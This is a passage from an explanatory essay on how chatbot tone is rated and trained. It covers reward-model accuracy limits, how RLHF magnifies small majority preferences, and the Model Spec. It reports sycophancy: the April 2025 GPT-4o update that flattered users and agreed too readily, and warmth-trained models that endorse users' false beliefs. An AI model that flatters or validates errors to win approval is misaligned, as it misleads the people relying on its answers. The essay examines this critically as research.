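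*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on 526 of the pairs. The models, which included GPT-5.2 (since superseded) and Kimi-K2.6, scored between 51 and 64 per cent and averaged about 58. Giving them a written list of criteria made little difference.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-5.2 chose a different text on 46 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62 per cent. Each of these pairs produces one right answer and one wrong one, which pulls a model's accuracy towards 50 per cent. On the remaining pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent overall. Some of the errors therefore come from a bias towards one position rather than an inability to judge writing.

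### A limit of 66 per cent

The raters for WritingPreferenceBench scored texts that someone else had requested. In HUMAINE, people talk to two anonymous chatbots about whatever they like, then say which was better overall and on four dimensions, including communication style. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026 from 23,707 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. The data include 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

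Prolific tried to predict the overall winner from the conversations. Its predictions were right about 66 per cent of the time when they used measurements such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with a language model's ratings of quality. Predictions from sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, were right 59 per cent of the time.

The company then made three serious attempts to do better:

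- It asked a language model to read both conversations and choose the winner, and in some tests showed it the participant's reasons for earlier choices. Accuracy changed by about one point.
- It looked for hidden groups of people with different preferences. This brought no improvement.
- It had a language model explain choices whose outcomes it already knew, turned the explanations into new features, and scored conversations for those features without revealing the winner. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

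The third attempt shows that an explanation such as "this answer was more personal" can sound convincing once you know which answer won, but be useless for predicting the next winner.

Prolific leaves open whether the remaining 34 per cent is noise. People may be responding to something the company hasn't measured, or they may be inconsistent, and it has not yet run the repeat study that could separate these explanations. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that machines can't replace their judgments. But it published its failed attempts in some detail, and it claims only a limit on its own methods, which is fairly modest.

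In Prolific's factor analysis, a single factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variation in the five ratings people gave after each comparison. The match with the 66 per cent limit is probably a coincidence, although Prolific suggests that it probably isn't and that the single factor explains the limit. The 65 per cent measures how closely the five ratings move together, while the 66 per cent is how often a prediction from the conversation is right. If everyone chose an overall favourite by tossing a coin and then filled in the other ratings to match, the ratings would move together just as closely, but the predictions would be right only half the time.

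The single factor also suggests that people's ratings of communication style mostly follow their overall preference, which psychologists call a halo effect. A reward model trained on these ratings may mostly learn which chatbot people liked, and only a little about tone.

### Stable ways of judging

Prolific also compared each person's overall choice with their ratings on individual dimensions. In about 42 per cent of votes, the overall winner led on nearly every dimension and lost on none. In 41 per cent, it led on some and tied on the rest. In the other 17 per cent, it lost on at least one, as when someone chose a chatbot they trusted less. In one of the more specific patterns, people chose the friendlier answer even though it accomplished less.

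These patterns are partly personal. Among the 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, a person repeated a pattern about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even when the topics and chatbots differed. Some of this may reflect how people fill in forms, since someone who clicks the same side for every question would appear to judge very decisively.

A person's history helped predict whether they would choose a chatbot or call a tie, raising the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. It didn't help much in predicting which chatbot they would choose. Prolific concludes that when people do pick a winner, they largely agree about which answer is better.

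HUMAINE can't really establish this. Each person had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same pair, and nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. Most participants also made too few comparisons to reveal much about their taste, with only 2,386 making five or more.

A reward model trained on all the votes together could give flattery more than twice the weight it seems to deserve. When one chatbot was one standard deviation more sycophantic than the other, its odds of winning were 1.33 times as high. After Prolific controlled for each chatbot's overall strength, the figure fell to 1.12. In Bradley–Terry terms, these are score differences of 0.29 and 0.11, which would raise the more sycophantic chatbot's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 57 or 53 per cent.

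Prolific attributes the difference to weak chatbots that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards, because weak chatbots lose more often, so they would make flattery look less effective in the combined data. The smaller figure may still be the better estimate, but the reason for the difference is unclear.

### What makes an accuracy claim checkable

"Our reward model is 85 per cent accurate on tone" is almost impossible to evaluate. An invented claim that someone could check might read like this:

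Five adults from a representative US sample compared each of 1,000 pairs of answers for warmth, and we dropped no pairs. The reward model's choice matched that of a randomly chosen rater 66 per cent of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time. We estimate that the highest accuracy any model could reach is 70 per cent. On pairs that split the raters three to two, the model matched 52 per cent of votes.

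The claim names the raters because a model can be accurate for one group and not another. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, for example, creative-writing experts and lay readers favoured different passages. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found that the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The paper also recommends releasing each rater's labels, which would let outsiders calculate agreement.

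The number of dropped pairs can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of reward model does. In the earlier example, half the pairs split people 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, so removing the close half would raise the accuracy ceiling from 77.5 to 95 per cent. The near-human results on the Stanford Politeness Corpus also came from only its most and least polite quarters.

Filtering can inflate agreement figures as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons on a six-point scale. The researchers collected three to five ratings per pair and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the pair if any of these three still differed by more than two points, partly because they considered such tasks "overly subjective".

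This filter would produce a high kappa almost regardless of what the raters did. If three people marked the scale at random, about 28 per cent of pairs would pass, and the weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.8. The real raters were surely better than random, and removing outliers may be sensible for training on clear examples. But the 0.89 measures agreement only on the labels left after filtering, so it doesn't show how far people agree about answers. The share of ratings and pairs removed would be more informative.

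The agreement rate also has to come from the same pairs the developer used to test the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best Bradley–Terry reward model scored 97.8 per cent on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, but 79.8 per cent on a benchmark of real human preferences. The main results don't include how much people agreed on those preferences, so we can't tell whether the model missed many preferences that most people share or was already close to the highest accuracy that people's disagreement allows.

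The same information would help explain why extra data improves predictions of objective preferences but not subjective ones, a finding that Liu and colleagues cite. More data can't raise accuracy above the ceiling, but if accuracy stalls well below it, the stall must have another cause. The 66 per cent in HUMAINE and the 79.8 per cent come from different comparisons by different people, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the higher one is suspiciously high.

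Finally, results for close and clear pairs need to be separate, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Their small model for judging graphic designs was right 61.1 per cent of the time overall, about as often as a single designer when the calculation leaves out that designer's own vote. The breakdown is less flattering:

| Designers' votes | Model matches the majority |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 60.0% |
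| 3–2 | 60.2% |

All five designers agreed about the pairs in the top row, yet the model got more than a third of them wrong. Its overall score was close to a designer's, but it made mistakes that none of the designers made. For a reward model that judges tone, a similar mistake would be preferring an answer that everyone finds condescending.

The close pairs matter because, during training, the reward model mostly compares answers that the same language model wrote to the same request, and many of these will differ only slightly in tone. A reward model could score 90 per cent on pairs with one rude and one polite answer and still do no better than chance when both answers are polite.

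## What happens when a model is trained toward one style

When a small majority of people prefer one style, training the main model to score well with a reward model can make it use that style almost every time.

### How training magnifies a majority

If training maximised the reward alone, the ideal model would always give the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to stop the new model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the standard version, training maximises

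$$\text{average reward} - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to a request, and $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every answer, where *r* is the reward, and rearranging gives

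$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the warm or the brisk tax answer, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the warm one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the warm answer's reward is log 1.5 higher, so after training the warm answer is $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the brisk one. If β is 1, the model gives the warm answer 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model gives the warm answer 98 per cent of the time.

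| Raters preferring the warm answer | Warm answers, β = 1 | Warm answers, β = 0.5 | Warm answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Repeated training can have the same effect as a small β. If a developer trains a model with β at 1, then uses the result as the starting point for another round with the same reward, the share of warm answers rises from 60 to 69 to 77 per cent over successive rounds. After ten rounds it reaches 98 per cent, the same as after one round with β at 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a reward model that exaggerates people's preferences also produces a more uniform style.

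The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the warm answer 1 per cent of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to 37 per cent. The brisk answer would still be more common, even though most raters prefer the warm one.

The formula describes the best possible result of training, and real training usually stops short of it. A real model also can't adjust each answer separately. It learns habits, such as opening with a line of sympathy, and may apply them to requests that no rater saw.

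### Whether models' answers have narrowed

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether language models give varied answers to requests with no single right answer. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

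In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of the Qwen model both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

It is hard to say how much similarity is too much. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. In their test, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored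 above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61 per cent of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So some of the sameness is real, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

Counting ideas directly gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. In answers from 43 of the original models, the figure was 90.2 per cent. But people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they make it when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

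Neither study compares models before and after reward training, so neither can show that the training caused the sameness. Raters' tastes could be one cause. If 55 per cent of raters preferred a familiar metaphor to an equally good fresh one, the formula predicts that a model trained with β at 0.1 would produce the familiar one 88 per cent of the time. But these studies didn't measure whether raters prefer familiar text.

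The formula also implies that training makes unpopular answers rare without removing them. Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this. When they reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and they could classify fewer of the answers.

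Jiang and colleagues also examined how reward models score such answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. Scores from six leading reward models correlated less with people's average ratings when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them.

Part of this drop occurs because, as with Lahiri's news sentences, a correlation falls when the items differ less, even if the scoring is equally good. Still, errors on similar answers matter a great deal in training. If people like two answers equally and the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.4 points higher, training with β at 0.1 will make the model choose that answer over the other 98 per cent of the time.

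### What pooled votes reward

Some of the best evidence about which tone training would magnify comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In 2024, its researchers began to estimate how much of a model's rank came from style.

The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, adds style to the usual formula:

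$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots)$$

Here *s* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *w* is the weight that voters appear to give that difference. The researchers controlled for length and the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

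Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the controls. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' answers by tone into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. When Arena controlled for style and tone together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left out the formatting controls.

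A 64 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 0.58 points. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out giving very positive answers half the time, training would make more than 99 per cent of its answers very positive, even though more than a third of the votes went against them.

These win rates may exaggerate the effect of tone because cheerful models may also have given better answers, as Arena acknowledges. The regression compares models more fairly, but it can't separate tone from quality when the two vary together within one model's answers. The effect of tone also depends on context. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, which Arena suspects is because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

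Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *HUMT DUMT*, which examines whether people like chatbots to sound human. Their measure, HumT, uses the small language model GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. HumT uses only the first 300 characters, so it mainly measures how an answer opens.

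In five sets of human preference data, including one from Chatbot Arena, the answers people preferred were on average 1 to 4 per cent less human-like, as measured by HumT, than the ones they rejected. For greetings, the preferred answers were 3 per cent more human-like, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. HumT scores had a correlation of 0.45 with a similar measure of warmth.

The differences are small, and tone may not have caused them. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how to make code run asynchronously. The rejected answer says, "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the preferred one lists ways to do it. Readers would likely choose the second because it answers the question, whether or not they like a friendly tone.

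Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human. For each of 500 requests, three people compared its answer with the original model's. The majority preferred the less human answer for 40 per cent of requests and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people called the original "friendly" and "engaging", while others called it "too friendly". One person objected to the chatbot saying sorry when it can't feel anything.

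The two sets of results needn't conflict. "Fantastic choice of topic" is very positive without suggesting that the chatbot has feelings, while "I'm sorry, I don't know" sounds human without being cheerful. But a developer who asks whether people like warmth could get a yes or a no, depending on how they measure warmth.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened.

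OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

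An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights given to the two signals could do this. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer by 0.5 points, and user feedback favours a flattering one by 0.6. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. If feedback counts half as much as the main signal, the frank answer leads by 0.2 points overall, and the trained model gives it 88 per cent of the time. If feedback counts equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and the model gives the frank one 27 per cent of the time.

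OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because the users' response was positive, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

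The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also trained on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to consider blocking a release over personality problems, even when the metrics look good.

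The case shows that a developer may have to withdraw a model even when people approve of its individual answers. It is weaker evidence about why, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment. Neither of the two accounts reports how many users disliked the new tone.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

The next complaints were about too little warmth. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users found it "too reserved and professional". On 12 August, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users, and on 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". It reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests. In November it updated the model again and added more personality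 options.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that some paying users had preferred that model's conversational style and warmth. By then, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't measure how many people like a warm chatbot, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, they had to select it, and the newer models had since become warmer.

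OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026) describe two later changes: a February update to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant, and then a new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, which focused on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation.

Public complaints can't show whether users wanted warmth in August after rejecting it in April. Different people may have complained each time, and flattery isn't the same as warmth. Some users may also have objected mainly to the change, because they had grown used to GPT-4o. A developer who responds to whoever is complaining could keep moving the default back and forth without getting closer to what most people want.

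### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

Changing a model's tone can also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer answers.

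The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models made more mistakes on all four. They also tried adding a personal remark to each question, a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is London"), or both:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
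|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the average for the question alone is 7.4 points. Even that is a lot, because the original models were wrong only 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

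To check whether any extra training would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

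Answer length explained little of the difference. The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but after adjusting for length, the warm models' error rate was still 7 points higher. Instructing the original models to be warm sometimes had a similar effect, but it was smaller and less consistent.

This is strong evidence that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, at least with this method. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. Their instructions for making answers warmer encouraged validating language, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate false beliefs. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals. They trained the models by imitation rather than with a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much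 accuracy a developer would lose by rewarding warmth and correctness together.

The person who missed the tax deadline might be frightened and write, "I feel awful about this. I think the penalty stops growing after a month." When two replies are both correct, a rater can safely choose the warmer one. But a model trained on many such choices could learn to reassure the user about the penalty too, even if the user is wrong about it.

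### The case for one style

The simplest argument for a single style is that it pleases the most people. Suppose 60 per cent of users want the warm tax answer and the developer can't tell who they are. A model that always gives that answer satisfies 60 per cent of users, while one that gives it at random 60 per cent of the time satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²). On this view, training should magnify the majority's preference.

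The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on knowing what most people prefer. The evidence on warmth doesn't settle that, since Arena's voters favoured cheerful answers while the people in Cheng and colleagues' test were almost evenly divided. If only 48 per cent of people actually preferred the style being trained, the same training would favour the less popular style. The argument is also based only on how many people are satisfied. With a single style, the same 40 per cent are disappointed every time, and some of them may mind much more than the majority would mind a change.

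Predictability is a better reason to train a model toward one style. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns how to read it. If it says "this might be worth checking" only when it has found a serious problem, a regular user will take the phrase seriously, whether or not most people like it. A model that varied its tone at random would be harder to interpret. But this is an argument for keeping a style steady, which a developer could do separately for each user. It also counts against the frequent changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's default style.

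A developer might also want its model to have a recognisable character, like that of a newspaper or a novelist. A majority of people don't have to prefer that character either, just as nobody expects every reader to like the same newspaper. Some users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that they recognise a model's character and miss it when it's gone. Their attachment doesn't show that the character was good for them, so a developer has to justify its choice of character on other grounds.

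The last argument is that people agree about clear failures, even if they disagree about warmth. This mostly holds for insults. In the Stanford Politeness Corpus, raters agreed far more about the rudest requests than about those in the middle of the politeness range, although they were often not unanimous even about the rudest. A rule against insulting users would therefore have wide support, with an exception for users who ask for a roast.

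Flattery is different because people often reward it. The users who tried the April update liked it, and in HUMAINE a more sycophantic chatbot was slightly more likely to win. A developer therefore can't rely on votes to rule flattery out, but can reject it for misleading people. A chatbot that calls a weak business plan brilliant, or agrees that a growing tax penalty has stopped, is at fault even if every rater prefers its answer.

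## Style targets that do not assume everyone agrees

A developer can reject flattery for reasons that don't depend on how many raters like it. It can treat tone the same way by writing down the style it wants and rewarding answers that fit. Or it can let the right tone depend on the situation or the person asking. With either approach, raters don't have to share the same taste, although they may still have to agree about other things, such as what a rule means.

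### A written rule

With a written rule, the ground truth is whether an answer meets the rule's conditions. A tax-advice service might adopt these four:

1. One of the first two sentences tells the user what to do.
2. The answer contains at most one sentence of sympathy.
3. It contains no exclamation marks.
4. It doesn't talk down to the user.

Developers call such a checklist a rubric. A person or a language model checks an answer against each condition, and the reward is a weighted sum,

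$$r = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets condition *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is how much that condition counts.

Both tax answers meet the first three conditions, so which one gets the higher reward depends on whether the grader thinks "people sort this out all the time" talks down to the user. Training tends to produce this situation. Once a model has learned to leave out exclamation marks, that condition no longer separates its answers, and most of the remaining differences in reward come from the vague conditions. If graders agree 98 per cent of the time on each of the first three conditions and 60 per cent on the fourth, the 60 per cent figure is a better guide than the 88.5 per cent average to how reliably the reward separates such answers.

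### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a long written standard of this kind and says it trains its models to follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rules at the top. Users can override "user-level" defaults, but only explicitly. The weakest instructions are "guidelines", which hints in the conversation or the user's history can override. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

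OpenAI gives its model defaults, even though they are easily overridden, because it considered working out the better choice from general principles each time impractical and thought it would make the model less predictable. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for code could respond with a detailed explanation or with only a working program.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Separate guidance covered formatting, such as when to use bullet points. A grader can check formatting fairly easily, but even with a written instruction to be warm, the grader still has to decide what sounds warm.

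OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it now has five underlying values, including honesty and care, because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The company also retired most of the detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer.

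Under some firmer defaults, the model should still approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks it to take a side. It shouldn't assume someone wants a sympathetic verdict just because they seem to want to hear one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance.

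Part of the change was to remove whole user-level sections of the old Spec called "Love humanity" and "Be curious". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI was wrong to remove them as if they were matters of style. This complaint seems fair, because a model's attitude to people can affect what it advises as well as how it sounds.

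After the revision, a grader also needs information about a particular person to check whether the style suits them, whereas anyone can check for exclamation marks by reading the answer. OpenAI has given up some of the predictability it once cited as a reason for having defaults. It plans to share results from new training methods later, so outsiders can't yet tell how well its models judge what people prefer.

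### Which conditions graders agree about

A rubric is only as consistent as the people or models applying it. For their study of concepts that are hard to put into words, Spangher and colleagues also searched earlier research for figures on how far people agree about such concepts. These are some of the figures they cite:

| What people judged | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|
| Whether a forum post discloses something personal | 0.88 |
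| Whether a television scene is a parody | 0.82 |
| Whom a dark-humour meme makes fun of | 0.72 |
| How strongly a headline works as clickbait | 0.21 |
| Whether news is balanced and free from bias | 0.21 |
| How original a premise is | 0.19 |
| How good the arguments in public comments are | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| How funny a text is | 0.12 |

Some of these coefficients are kappas and others are alphas, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the third and fourth rows is large. People seem to agree fairly well when they identify something in a text, and poorly when they rate how good or how strong it is. The pattern may be less clear across all the concepts, since the table includes only those the researchers chose to mention.

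People could agree that a request contained an apology and still disagree about how polite it was. A developer could therefore replace the style target "The answer isn't condescending" with "The answer doesn't comment on the user's mistake". Graders would probably agree more about the second, but they would also penalise "Lots of people miss this deadline because the letter is confusing", which comments on the mistake and might be the kindest sentence in the answer.

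Clearer definitions can help too, as Yu and colleagues' decision tree seems to have done for formality, but readers may not share the definition.

### Concepts that are hard to convey in words

Developers who use rubrics assume they can put the style they want into words. Spangher and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on language models. One model labeled texts, and a second model wrote an instruction based on those labels. The first model then followed that instruction on fresh texts, and the researchers measured how well the old and new labels matched. A good match meant the second model had probably worked out the concept behind the labels.

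The researchers paired 14 models of different sizes in every combination and estimated how the match would change as models became more capable. As a standard, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Of 1,270 concepts, 321 already reached this standard. Another 884 were still improving with the most capable of the 14 models. The remaining 65 levelled off below the standard and stayed below it with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the other 14.

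The concepts that models could already convey were often local patterns, such as a joke's set-up and punchline. Those that levelled off were more likely to depend on who wrote a text and for whom. "Comic voice" is one, and the researchers also mention a community's in-jokes. This is only a tendency, since 23 per cent of the 65 concepts were in the identity and social groups category. The study didn't cover warmth in chatbot answers, so we don't know which group warmth would belong to.

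Adding examples to the instruction hardly helped. For each of 449 concepts, the researchers added two texts that fitted it and two that didn't. Results improved by more than noise would normally explain on 42 concepts with one model and 43 with another. Only four concepts were in both groups, about as many as chance would produce. A developer who can't define the voice it wants may therefore gain little from adding a few samples to a rubric, though human graders might learn more from samples than these models did.

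People often understand the difficult concepts. The researchers found figures on human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed at least moderately on 28 of those 37 (76 per cent). The researchers also found figures for 679 concepts that models could convey or were getting better at conveying, and people agreed at least moderately on only 47 per cent of these. This group includes how funny a text is.

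These comparisons are rough, because a language model did the literature search and decided which studies matched which concepts. But they suggest that a rubric can fail in two ways. A model may be unable to apply a concept that people agree on, such as the target of a piece of satire. Or two models may agree closely on what "funny" means when people don't. The reward would then be consistent but would not represent any shared human judgment. The method can't detect this second problem, because one model can pass a wrong rule to another accurately.

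Despite the experiment's result, a model might still learn the 65 concepts from rewards. The second model in the experiment had to state each concept in words, but a model in training only has to produce answers that score well. It might pick up a comic voice that nobody can define, if the grader can recognise that voice. To teach such a voice, the developer would probably do better to ask people who know it to compare answers than to keep lengthening the rubric.

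### A style that depends on the situation

A developer can instead define the right tone as the one that suits the user's situation. The ground truth is then a judgment about a kind of case, such as "someone frightened who has never filed a tax return". That judgment could come from frightened first-time filers or from people who advise them. The reward becomes $r(x, s, y)$, a score for answer *y* to request *x* in situation *s*, so the ranking of the same two answers can reverse when the situation changes.

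Suppose half the people who ask the tax question are worried and half are busy. Nine in ten worried people prefer the warm answer, and eight in ten busy people prefer the brisk one. Always giving the warm answer would satisfy 55 per cent of people. A model that always identified the situation correctly and matched its tone to it would satisfy 85 per cent. If it identified the situation correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would satisfy 71 per cent. Below about 57 per cent accuracy, it would satisfy more people by giving everyone the warm answer.

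So a lot depends on how well a model can identify the situation. In a related test, *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether automatic measures could tell which of two texts was closer in style to a short sample of someone's writing. The texts came from eight sources, including song lyrics, news articles, work emails and scientific abstracts.

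| The choice | GPT-4.1 | Style embedding | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same writer and source, or a different writer and source | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.9% |
| Same writer, or a different writer from the same source | 80.7% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| AI text imitating the writer, or AI text with no sample to imitate | 67.8% | 57.5% | 63.1% |

The word-overlap measure, BLEU, counts short sequences of words that two texts share. All three measures did well when the texts came from different sources. This suggests that software can easily tell a song lyric from a scientific abstract, although the subject matter must have helped. The researchers treat this comparison as a basic check that any useful measure should pass.

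But a grader that can recognise a register also has to know which one suits the request, and the request may give little indication. A model could copy the user's register, answering "hey missed the tax deadline lol what now" just as casually. That might suit someone who finds the situation funny, but someone who writes "lol" out of nerves might prefer the tone of a professional adviser.

The revised Spec puts more weight on this sort of inference, with a new subsection on considering context, including conversations, memories and other evidence of what a person wants. As Mowshowitz describes the guidance, the model should adjust to a user's history without generalising too far from it, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. These limits are sensible, but each requires judgment. If someone wanted a brisk answer about a spreadsheet last week, a grader still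 has to decide whether they would want the same for a question about a tax deadline.

There is little evidence yet on how well models make such judgments about tone. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 partly to make it better at adapting its tone to the context, but the release note includes no measurements.

### A style for each person

If tone is a matter of taste, the ground truth for an answer could be whether the person who receives it likes it, even if other people disagree. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can show that people are divided about an answer, but a personal reward model has to predict whether a particular user will like it.

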